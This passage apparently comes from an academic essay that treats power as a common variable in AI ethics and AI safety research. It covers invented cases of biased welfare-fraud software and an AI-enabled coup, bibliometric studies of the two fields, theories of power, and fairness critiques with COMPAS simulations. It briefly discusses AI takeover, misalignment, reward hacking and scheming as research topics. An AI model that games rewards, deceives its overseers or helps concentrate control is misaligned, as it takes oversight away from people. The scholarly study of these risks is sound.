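# Who gains control through AI: power as a common variable in research on algorithmic injustice and AI catastrophe

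## Two bodies of research and the proposal to join them

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly work in one of two fields. AI ethics is about harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and harsher control at work. AI safety is about keeping highly capable systems under human direction, and part of it concerns catastrophes in which AI systems take control away from people or a few people use AI to seize a state. The fields have separate founding texts and largely separate authors, and some researchers in each regard the other's work as a distraction or as too vague to act on. But several writers have proposed that both fields study how AI changes who controls whom.

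Two invented cases illustrate the idea. In the first, a welfare agency buys software that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. The developers built it from records of past investigations, and because investigators used to look harder at immigrants, it gives immigrants' claims high scores even when they are honest. The agency suspends payment when a score is high, and few claimants can find out why. A hiring program built from a company's past choices can disadvantage women in much the same way. In the second case, a head of state replaces most soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. Enough of the old officials could have prevented the arrest of the opposition by refusing the order, but he can now carry out the arrests without anyone else's agreement.

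An ethics researcher would normally describe the first case as unfair treatment of a group, and a safety researcher would describe the second as the risk of a coup. Under the proposal, both are shifts in control, to the agency in the first case and to the ruler in the second. The essay *We are fighting a shared battle* goes further than earlier attempts to reconcile the fields by treating all the key harms as instances of power concentrating in and through AI.

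"Power" is a loose word, so this section uses four narrower terms. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do, accept or undergo what they otherwise would not. *Power-to* is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, regardless of who else they affect. *Leverage* is the influence people have because others need their work, consent or cooperation and would be worse off without it. *Power concentration* occurs when a few people or organizations gain a growing share of control over decisions that affect many people.

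The second case is mainly about leverage. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assesses how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Its summary starts from the point that even dictators need personnel to use military force and civil servants to govern. A ruler whose AI systems do that work no longer has to care whether those people would refuse. The benefit claimants, by contrast, had little leverage to lose, since the agency never needed their cooperation to turn them down. The agency gains power-over, because it can now act on many more people at low cost and with less explanation. If the software only repeats what prejudiced investigators were already doing at the same scale, the injustice is real, but control may not have shifted.

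### Where the split came from

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, though each has older roots. AI safety began with philosophical arguments. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more capable than people could end humanity if its goals were wrong. Researchers now call this failure misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned this worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that they cannot check in full. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good,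 shaped the field by treating the prevention of human extinction as a moral priority.

AI ethics grew out of tests of systems already in use. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), counts two such tests among the field's sources. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. Conferences on fairness and accountability became venues for this research.

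The fields also disagree about what a failure is. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers tend to trace failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social institutions whose old inequalities the system encodes and spreads. A safety researcher would ask whether the welfare software does what the agency wanted, and an ethics researcher would ask why the agency's goals should be the standard.

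Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints. Ethics researchers object that attention to improbable future disasters takes money and talent away from harms that marginalized people suffer now. Engineers answer that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model. The first complaint has caused the most bitterness. In 2023, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once everyone is extinct, the other issues no longer matter. Silva sees answers like this as the central problem. In her view, safety researchers distinguish catastrophe from mere bias more by who is harmed than by how severe the harm is.

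A common variable appeals to people tired of this quarrel because, if bias and takeover are points on one scale, work on one does not take time away from the other.

### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller made the first large measurement. They took 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither. That left 6,442. They labeled each paper by its mix of safety and ethics terms, and each author by the mix across all of that author's papers. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of the links connect authors in the same field.

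The 83.1% figure overstates the gap. If links formed at random between two groups of similar size, about half would still fall inside a group. Co-authors also share at least one paper, which helps to set both their labels, so their labels will tend to match even if nobody prefers their own side. Authors with terms from both lists in their record make up 51% of the network, but the calculation probably left them out or assigned each of them to the nearer side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay in the field, and these two rates give exactly 83.1% overall if the network contains no mixed authors.

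Roytburg and Miller claim that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. Co-authorship networks have hubs, and most of the shortest paths between almost any two groups in this one would run through them.

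Distance in the co-authorship network is better evidence. Of the pairs that match a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected that closely, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so they look more like a scattered field than a closed group.

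Co-authorship is weak evidence of what people read or argue with. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) instead compared the vocabulary of 3,555 papers, split about evenly between AI ethics and AI safety, and sorted the risks and remedies each set discusses. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, facial recognition, lack of recourse against automated decisions, and software that manages workers. Catastrophic risk, systems that improve themselves, and malicious tampering by outsiders with an agent's reward signal came up almost only in the safety papers. Both sets covered the difficulty of explaining what a model does, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor documentation of data, and malicious use. The two sets came closest on the question of how to learn human values and build them into a system.

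Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper on how far it engages with the other field's positions and how far it integrates the other field's concerns with its own. Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% of all |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
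| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

A paper in compartmentalized coexistence presents the other field's concerns beside its own without arguing about them. In critical bridging, the writers engage with the other field's position and produce work that draws on both, such as using a safety training method to ask whose values a model should follow. Radical confrontation rejects the other field's framing outright, and is more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mention ethics.

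The 95.4% figure also needs careful interpretation. Most papers in any technical field address a narrow problem, and a paper on a better fairness test has little reason to discuss loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded work labeled "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, so they left out some of the papers most likely to connect the two fields. Their check on the model's scores was fairly weak too. They labeled 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately (kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). The values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own labels where they found those reasons persuasive. The finding that engagement is rare would probably survive a stricter check, but the exact counts in the three small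 modes might change.

A survey by Bo and colleagues is consistent with both studies. Among 93 researchers from across the two fields, those with a technical focus collaborated less across disciplines than the others did. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring the fields together, so the wider population may well be more divided than their sample.

### What conference papers leave out

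On this subject, conference papers are a convenient but poor proxy for a research community. Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences using a narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller's, one that covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Of the papers they had labeled as safety that Silva could match, only 27.3% met her definition. Most of the rest were about ordinary reliability or used words like "safe" in some other technical sense. The two classifications agreed much more on ethics, at 81.1%. Much of the "safety community" whose isolation Roytburg and Miller measured therefore consists of people who make ordinary machine-learning systems more robust.

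Even on the narrow definition, very little safety research is about catastrophe. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, but Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about containing an uncooperative AI system, detecting scheming (an AI system deceiving its overseers), testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labor and 27 about surveillance and policing, compared with 1,778 about fairness and discrimination. The 113 papers on catastrophe, labor, and surveillance and policing, the topics closest to questions of control, make up under 2% of the two fields' output at these conferences. Silva's model read only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed discussions deeper in the text, but the imbalance is too large for that to change the proportions much.

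Writing on coups and takeover appears largely in books, online forums and institute reports such as *AI-Enabled Coups*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss debates on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where much safety discussion takes place. The search terms listed in Roytburg and Miller's appendix do not include any for coups, or for people using AI to concentrate power in their own hands. Their ethics terms include "power asymmetry" and "digital colonialism", and their safety terms include "power-seeking" and "loss of control", which in safety research usually refer to the behavior of AI systems.

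The two studies show that the fields are fairly separate, but leave open whether their subjects are. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which would make it easier to bring the fields together. But the overlap that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found is mostly in methods and governance, e.g. how to explain a model or test it properly, and two groups can share methods while studying different things. Power comes up in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results mainly in disputes over who should have access to AI models, and in their list of open problems, which includes how to place today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on "a common continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency".

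A continuum of that kind would have to connect the treatment of benefit claimants, workers and people under surveillance to the conditions under which a small group, or an AI system, could control a society against its will. Using the same word for both does not establish that connection. The question is whether AI shifts control toward those who run it in a way that links the two, so that researchers can use evidence about one to learn about the other.

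## What theories of power find in an AI system

Social scientists and philosophers disagree about what it takes for one party to have power over another. The welfare agency that suspends payments based on its fraud scores illustrates the disagreement. Depending on the definition, the agency's power lies in what it makes claimants do, what it chooses to look for, how claimants come to see themselves, or what it could do to them if it wished. One influential definition does not count a suspension as power.

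### Decisions, agendas and wants

The political scientist Robert Dahl supplied the usual starting point in 1957. A has power over B, Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power*, to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

His example is a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. Similarly, if 5% of benefit claimants would send the agency a year of bank statements without any threat, and 85% would do so when it threatens to suspend their benefits, the agency's power over them in this respect is 0.80.

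Dahl's definition of power compares what a person does with what they would have done otherwise, which makes it useful for testing whether software adds to an agency's power. If investigators would have demanded the same statements from the same people without the software, it has added nothing. But the definition covers only what people do, so it misses a claimant whose payment stops overnight, unless researchers stretch "do" to include going without the money.

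*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) sets stricter conditions. A has power over B only if the two want different things, B knows what A wants, and B gives way for fear of a loss that A threatens. In the paper's example, an armed sentry orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger stops because he fears the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If he rushes the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force and failed to get obedience. An unannounced suspension is also force without power, because a claimant who does not know that a change of address raised her score has no demand to comply with. The agency would have more power in this sense if it published its rules and warned people first.

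Bachrach and Baratz are better known for nondecision-making, which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues through a community's dominant values and accepted procedures. They had introduced the idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), partly to criticize Dahl's study of New Haven, which judged power by who got their way in actual decisions. The welfare agency, for example, could have bought software that finds people who qualify for benefits and never claim them. If its call for bids mentions only overpayments, nobody has to vote that alternative down. Claimants' complaints then arrive as appeals about individual payments, and no office is responsible for hearing complaints about the software's purpose.

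Critics objected that nobody can observe a decision that never took place. Bachrach and Baratz answered that researchers can still observe the grievance and the rules that hold it back. They cite a study of a small town where school administrators kept serious complaints to themselves because they knew the town's rural values and custom of unanimous votes were against them.

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, whose main essay dates from 1974, argues that this is still too narrow because it requires a grievance. In his view, the most effective use of power prevents grievances by shaping what people perceive and want. If claimants have come to believe that anyone asking for help should expect suspicion, they have no complaint for the agency to suppress. Lukes's basic definition, that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests, is also wider than the others and covers the suspension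 itself.

Lukes distinguishes between making a difference to a result and doing enough to bring it about, while Dahl's formula treats them as the same. Suppose a prejudiced caseworker and the software would each have stopped the same payment. Lukes counts both as exercising power because each did enough to stop it, even though neither made a difference to the result. So although the agency has gained no control over the claimant, it cannot excuse the software by saying that its staff would have done the same.

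Lukes's view makes it hard to tell manufactured consent from real consent. He accepts that the researcher has to give grounds for saying what people would otherwise have wanted, and to name the mechanism that changed it. His model is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted on pollution in 1949, while Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, did not do so until 1962. A similar study of fraud software could compare districts that adopted it in different years. To support Lukes, it would have to find that people who qualified had stopped thinking they should apply. A fall in applications would not be enough, because people may stay away out of fear.

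### Observation, exposure and organization

The French philosopher Michel Foucault looked for power in routine record-keeping. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he described how prisons, schools and hospitals make people governable by examining them. An examination produces a file that compares a person with a norm, and the person starts to behave with the file in mind. His best-known illustration is Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot tell whether a guard is watching. On this account, the welfare software creates a new kind of person, the high-risk claimant, and has effects long before any payment stops. A claimant who does not know what raises her score may turn down a loan from her brother in case the deposit looks like income.

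Foucault also held that power and knowledge produce each other, which fits this program, where the investigators' extra scrutiny of immigrants produced the evidence that immigrants are risky. But he offers no clear standard for telling a harmful classification from a useful one, such as a diagnosis. The philosopher Nancy Fraser made this objection in 1981, and critics still make it.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit does offer a standard in *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. Domination is exposure to another's unchecked ability to interfere, even if the other never uses it, so a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, officials dominate a claimant whose money arrives every month if they could stop it at will. Checks that claimants can rely on, such as a duty to give reasons and an independent tribunal, reduce domination.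 Cheap software extends the agency's reach to many more people, but it does not create domination by itself. If appeals were quick and fair, the agency would dominate hardly anyone, even if immigrants still faced more false accusations. Pettit's theory is therefore much better for identifying the lack of recourse than the prejudice.

On a larger scale, the sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) traces power to four kinds of organization: ideological (control over meanings and norms), economic, military, and political (a state's central regulation of its territory). An actor can hold one kind of power without holding the others. The agency has political power, some economic power through the payments, and a little ideological power if the public believes a numerical score is neutral.

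In a 1984 essay, Mann also distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout the country, and modern democracies have a great deal of it. Fraud-detection software adds to infrastructural power, but Mann's categories don't distinguish between false accusations that fall on immigrants and those that fall on everyone equally.

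### When algorithmic power is justified

Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives one of the fullest philosophical accounts of how these ideas apply to AI. Lazar concentrates on power-over, in which he includes any substantial effect on a person's prospects, options, beliefs or desires, so the suspension qualifies. He asks how large and reliable the effect is, how much of the person's life it reaches, and how many people the same party can affect. Automation tends to increase all of these. For example, a penalty that follows automatically weighs more on people's choices than one officials often forget to apply, even if it is no harsher.

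His example of concentration is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Before such programs, people could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. A vendor that sells fraud-detection software to a dozen welfare agencies has similar influence over their decisions.

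Lazar argues that power needs justifying even when its results are good, because it can restrict freedom, sets some people above others, and takes decisions away from the community. His three tests are whether power serves a justified end, whether it follows a proper procedure, and whether the right people exercise it. Recovering money from real fraudsters may well pass the first test. The agency fails the second, which requires that people can understand and contest a decision. An agency acting under a statute has a better claim to exercise this power than a vendor's engineers, but those engineers may have chosen how high a score triggers suspension. According to Jørgensen (2023), in *Comments on Seth Lazar's 'Algorithmic Governance and Political Philosophy'*, the central insight of Lazar's related lectures is that such design choices are a form of governing.

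The test of who should exercise power is the least familiar in engineering, and Lazar illustrates it with the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google allowed contact-tracing apps to work properly on their phones only through a system that protected privacy but could not help manual contact tracers. Lazar objects that this decision belonged to public health authorities, even if the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health.

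In an earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out that power is legitimate and in the right hands. So it would not be enough for the agency's auditors to understand the scores. It is harder to say how much explanation would be enough. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that the prevailing philosophical understanding of legitimacy, which philosophers developed mostly with states in mind, is poorly suited to judging automated decision systems.

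These tests already go beyond asking whether a system is biased, and the sociologist Mike Zajko criticizes that question more directly in *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020). He argues that "bias" usually means either that a system is inaccurate or that its results are undesirable, and that a perfectly accurate system can still reproduce an unjust society. A world without bias could be one in which everyone is "equally surveilled and controlled". For example, the developers of the fraud software could equalize the rate of false accusations by wrongly flagging more citizens, but this would leave more people without money.

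Zajko's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how often work on fairness leaves control unchanged. His argument also only partly fits the proposal that AI shifts power. He calls most AI "conservative" because it preserves and strengthens existing inequalities, but only strengthening them shifts power. A researcher would need different evidence for each effect.

### Whether power needs a holder

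Dahl limits power to relations among people, although he includes offices and governments. The limit is practical, since human relations are difficult enough to study, and his formula does not require A to be human. For him, though, the software is one of the agency's means.

Lazar thinks AI systems can hold power themselves. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. A program that applies its owners' rules is only a tool, but a system may hold power when its behavior comes from its own learning and its speed and scale put it beyond its owners' control. He regards chatbots such as ChatGPT as fairly clear cases.

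The fraud software probably fails this test, since the agency can switch it off and the same claim always gets the same score. The case of chatbots is less clear than Lazar suggests, because the company behind one can retrain or withdraw it but cannot foresee each answer. The company holds the power if "effective control" means being able to stop the system, but the chatbot may hold some if it means directing what the system tells each user. Lazar does not say exactly where the line is. He does say that a system can have power without being conscious or a moral agent, so AI systems would not need to be either for an *AI takeover*, in which they gain control over people against people's wishes.

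It is harder to say whether power is at work in a market. Suppose landlords and lenders start buying the agency's scores, each for their own reasons, and people with high scores can no longer rent or borrow anywhere, although nobody decided on that result. Lazar argues that social structures help determine who has power but that only agents exercise it, and that other concepts can describe the unfair outcome. Pettit also requires an agent, which may be a company or another organized group. Lukes, by contrast, thinks the established practices of institutions can shut people out without anyone choosing it. Mann goes further with "diffused power", which spreads through a population without commands, and he gives market exchange as an example. Foucault thought that power relations follow intelligible aims although no individual designed them.

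Both answers raise a problem. If only agents have power, people could lose their influence to automation across a whole economy without anyone necessarily gaining power. If markets have power too, it is unclear whom to hold responsible. The concept of leverage avoids some of this difficulty, because people can lose leverage without anyone in particular taking it.

### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

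Describing power as "shifting" from claimants to the agency suggests that the total is fixed, which the sociologist Talcott Parsons denied. As Lukes recounts, Parsons compared power to bank credit, since it grows when people have justified confidence in their leaders, and everyone can benefit. Hannah Arendt similarly defined power as the ability of people to act together. Lukes objects that both describe power-to and lose sight of conflict. He prefers to call cooperation "influence" when the parties' interests do not conflict, but this choice of terms does not settle whether the total can change. Mann kept both ideas, distinguishing the distributive power that one party has over another from the collective power that people gain by cooperating.

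The welfare case supports Mann. If the agency used its data to find people who were missing out on benefits, those people would gain power-to without the agency losing any. The agency would probably gain power-over as well, because it would know more about them and more of them would depend on it. One party can also lose power without another gaining it. An agency that has dismissed everyone able to judge a claim without the software has less control over its own decisions, and its claimants have not gained any. Bachrach and Baratz give an example from the Second World War, when the German occupiers killed civilian hostages to secure obedience but stiffened resistance instead.

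For most of what AI changes, evidence that one side has lost control does not show that the other side has gained it, so researchers have to measure both. The exceptions are things like command of an army, where the total amount of control is close to fixed.

### A biased decision and a coup

The theories of Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, Pettit, and Lazar can describe both the agency's treatment of claimants and the earlier case of the coup, in which a ruler replaces his soldiers and officials with AI. Foucault's theory is useful mainly for the agency, and Mann's mainly for the coup. Lukes's basic definition covers both cases, but his distinctive idea is better at explaining why people accept a regime than how someone seizes power.

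Here, Dahl's formula has to measure the officials' power over the ruler. Suppose the opposition had a 90% chance of staying free if the officials refused to make arrests, and a 10% chance if they made them. The officials' power to prevent the arrests was 0.80, and it falls to zero once AI systems do their work. The agency's power over its claimants in the earlier example was also 0.80, but this does not show that the agency and the officials had equal power. Dahl found no valid way to combine the range of behavior affected, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it was pointless to ask which of them had more power unless there was a reason to treat the two relationships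 as comparable. Placing bias and takeover on a single continuum requires such a reason.

Bachrach and Baratz explain why the officials' power was easy to overlook. Officials may have carried out a ruler's every order for twenty years only because he avoided giving orders they would refuse. Replacing them with AI removes that restraint, although the record of obedience looks the same before and after.

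Arendt thought that even tyrants need the organized support of some group. Her definition therefore has the strange result that a ruler who needs nobody has violence at his disposal but very little power. She saw this difficulty in *On Violence* (1970), where she wrote that robot soldiers might one day let a single man destroy whomever he pleased, and that only this could overturn power's advantage over violence.

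Mann would call the ruler's gain a large increase in despotic power that rests on military power, a more precise description of coups than the other theories offer. Foucault complained that political thought was still preoccupied with the king, and he deliberately turned away from the question of who controls the state.

Pettit's theory comes closest to describing both cases in the same terms. The claimant and the citizen are both exposed to someone whose power they cannot check, and this is true of the citizen even if the ruler is kind and arrests nobody. Some philosophers of freedom, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, give weight to the risk of interference rather than its possibility, so for them much would depend on what the ruler was likely to do. Lazar's tests also apply to both cases, and a coup by definition fails his test of who may exercise power.

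Even so, the two can occur separately. For example, a welfare agency could dominate its claimants for decades in a country where soldiers would still refuse to arrest the opposition.

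## The critical fairness view: ask who sets the algorithm's goal

Much research on AI fairness tries to make systems like the welfare agency's fraud software treat groups alike. Critical fairness scholars object that this doesn't address who chose the software's purpose or who could change it. In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the computer scientist Pratyusha Ria Kalluri argued that "fair" and "good" are vague enough to be applied to any AI system, and that it is better to ask how a system shifts power. The welfare agency could call its software good because it saves public money, and fair because it is equally accurate for immigrants and citizens. But those qualities would not help a claimant who wants the agency to look for unpaid benefits instead of fraud.

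Kalluri's question has become a maxim, which *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) recommends to product managers. It advises them to trace harms to imbalances of power instead of treating gender bias, racial bias and so on as separate defects. A manager who follows this advice still needs a way to tell whether power has shifted.

Researchers can begin by collecting data on the people in charge. In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her field to "study up", meaning to study elites as closely as it studied the poor. *Studying up*, by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues (2020), applies the idea to American bail hearings, where judges often see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Fairness debates usually focus on how these scores treat different groups of defendants, but Barabas and colleagues asked about the judges.

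Barabas and others also built a risk score for judges. Scores for defendants often predict "failure to appear" in court. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a score that predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the Constitution, which the team defined as a bail decision that left someone in jail for more than 48 hours. Courts collect facts such as age, marital status and education about defendants but not about judges, so the team searched the web for these facts. Their best model had a 79% chance of ranking a randomly chosen case of failure to adhere above a randomly chosen other case. On the same standard measure, the Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants, reaches 66.4%.

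The two models predict different events from different records, so these numbers do not show that judges are more predictable than defendants. The 48-hour rule is also crude, because a judge can hold someone that long after a proper hearing. MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* page calls the project speculative, and the project is probably most informative about access to data. The team had obtained the court records for an earlier study of bail decisions, which the state paused because it thought using its own data to study judges was too politically risky. Defendants have no similar way to stop a court from scoring them.

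In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) studied people in power by interviewing judges in four large criminal courts. The judges used risk scores strategically to cope with conflicting pressures, which suggests that a score's effect depends partly on what the judge needs it for.

### How a fair algorithm can serve its owner

Kasy and Abebe (2021), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, express the critique mathematically. For example, an employer decides whether to hire each applicant (W = 1) or not (W = 0). *Merit*, M, is whatever the employer cares about, such as how much the applicant would produce, and c is the cost of hiring them. The employer tries to maximize the average of W × (M − c).

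A *fairness metric* is a statistical test of whether an algorithm treats groups alike. The one that Kasy and Abebe concentrate on, predictive parity, requires the people hired from each group to have the same average merit:

E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0]

Here E stands for an average and A marks which of two groups a person belongs to.

Suppose merit, M, is 1 for people who would do the job well and 0 for everyone else, and c lies between 0 and 1. An employer with perfect predictions would hire everyone with M = 1 and nobody else. Average merit among the people hired would then be 1 in both groups, so predictive parity would hold no matter how many people from each group the employer turned away.

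Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job with late shifts. Six hundred of the men but only 200 of the women can work those shifts, mostly because more of the women look after children. The employer hires these 800, who all do well, and passes the test even though nobody has asked whether the job needs late shifts.

Under this definition, an algorithm can be unfair only if the employer departs from its own goal (out of prejudice, for instance), measures merit badly or predicts it imperfectly. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) extends the result to other common fairness metrics, including equal error rates, and shows that they are nearly satisfied whenever profit is close to its maximum. He calls it an ideological "sleight of hand" to substitute the interests of owners for those of disadvantaged groups.

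The extension is weaker for small groups. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 applicants would do well, 200 of them from a small minority. If all good workers are equally profitable, an employer who hires the other 4,800 but only half of the 200 gives up just 2% of its possible profit. Kasy's formula allows for this, since its limit on unfairness gets looser as the group gets smaller. A comparison of error rates would reveal the discrimination, because the employer rejected half of the qualified minority applicants and none of the other qualified ones.

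### Jail time under three sets of scores

Kasy and Abebe tested their argument on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending. The records became famous in 2016, when ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

Kasy and Abebe compared the actual scores, which run from 1 to 10, with two invented alternatives. In the affirmative-action scenario, they lowered each Black defendant's score by one point and raised each white defendant's by one. In the perfect-prediction scenario, they gave a 10 to everyone who reoffended within two years and a 1 to everyone else. They counted any score above 4 as high and estimated how long each defendant would have spent in jail.

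| Scenario | High scorers who reoffended (Black / white) | Mean days in jail (Black / white) | Gap in mean days | Interquartile range of days, all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Status quo | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves down the table, as the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white high scorers falls from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to zero. Meanwhile, the gap in mean jail time rises from about 12 to 23 days, and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of defendants) rises from about 24 days to 60.

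Kasy and Abebe write that inequality increases at each step, both between the races and within them. But in their figures, the racial gap nearly doubles from affirmative action to the status quo, then shrinks by half a day under perfect prediction. Almost all of the increase in the interquartile range comes with perfect prediction. Affirmative action narrows the racial gap mainly by keeping white defendants in jail longer. On average, they spend 7.4 more days in jail than under the status quo, while Black defendants spend only 3.9 fewer. Judging the scenarios by the gap alone would therefore count the extra jail time for white defendants as an improvement.

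The overall mean rises by 13 days under perfect prediction, which is a little odd. About as many defendants get a high score as before (48% instead of 49%), and the estimated effect of a high score seems to be roughly 70 to 90 days for most people, so moving high scores from some defendants to others should hardly change the mean. Part of the rise, and perhaps part of the wider spread, may come from how Kasy and Abebe filled in jail times that nobody could observe.

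The estimates also depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that risk scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features (race, sex, age, criminal record and degree of charge). Suppose two men match on all of these but one is homeless. Homelessness might raise his score and also keep him in jail because he cannot pay bail. The method would then attribute to the score days in jail that homelessness caused. The simulation also assumes that judges would respond to the altered scores as they did to the real ones.

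Swiss evidence on help for unemployed people supports the same conclusion as the simulation, which was about punishment. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) used 2003 records of about 100,000 unemployed people to simulate employment offices that use predicted risk to decide who gets training and similar help. In these records, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed. When the predictions were forced to pass two standard fairness tests, the offices targeted help less well, which undermined efforts to reduce long-term unemployment and close the gender gap. This is likely because women's risk was higher, and a test that requires equal predictions hides that difference.

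Zezulka and Genin also point out that the same prediction can support opposite policies. The employment service in Flanders uses risk scores to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's employment service planned to offer people with very poor prospects only limited support, reasoning that programs would not help them much. A fairness test of the scores cannot distinguish between these policies.

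### Inferring power from decisions

Kasy and Abebe also propose a way to measure power. Economists often start with the value that society places on each person's gains and then work out the best rule. Kasy and Abebe start with the rule and work backward. Their *implied welfare weights* are the values that would have to be placed on different people's gains for an observed decision rule to be the best one. If ω is a person's weight, Y¹ − Y⁰ is what they would gain from being treated, and c is the cost of treatment, then the best rule treats that person when

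ω × (Y¹ − Y⁰) > c

Suppose treatment costs 100. If the decision-maker treats someone who would gain 200, that person's weight must be above 100/200, or 0.5. If the decision-maker leaves out someone who would gain 400, that person's weight must be below 100/400, or 0.25. The rule therefore implies that a given gain is worth more than twice as much when it goes to the first person.

Kasy and Abebe suggest that the weights can serve as one measure of people's effective social power. But the weights show whose interests a rule serves, and those people may not be the ones who can change it. A benevolent dictator might give the poorest people the highest weights and still dominate them, in Pettit's sense, because he could reverse the policy whenever he liked. Kasy and Abebe also ask who owns the data and who picks the algorithm's objective. To answer those questions, a researcher would have to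 look at contracts, statutes and failed attempts to change the rule, which the formula doesn't include.

The weights can also make ignorance look like indifference. Suppose the decision-maker gives both people a weight of 0.6 but wrongly believes that the second would gain only 150. Treating the first is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is more than the cost, while treating the second seems worth 0.6 × 150 = 90, which is less. The decision-maker makes the same decisions as before, despite valuing both people equally. The weights are therefore most useful where the decision-maker has good information about who would benefit.

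### Whether algorithmic fairness is a category error

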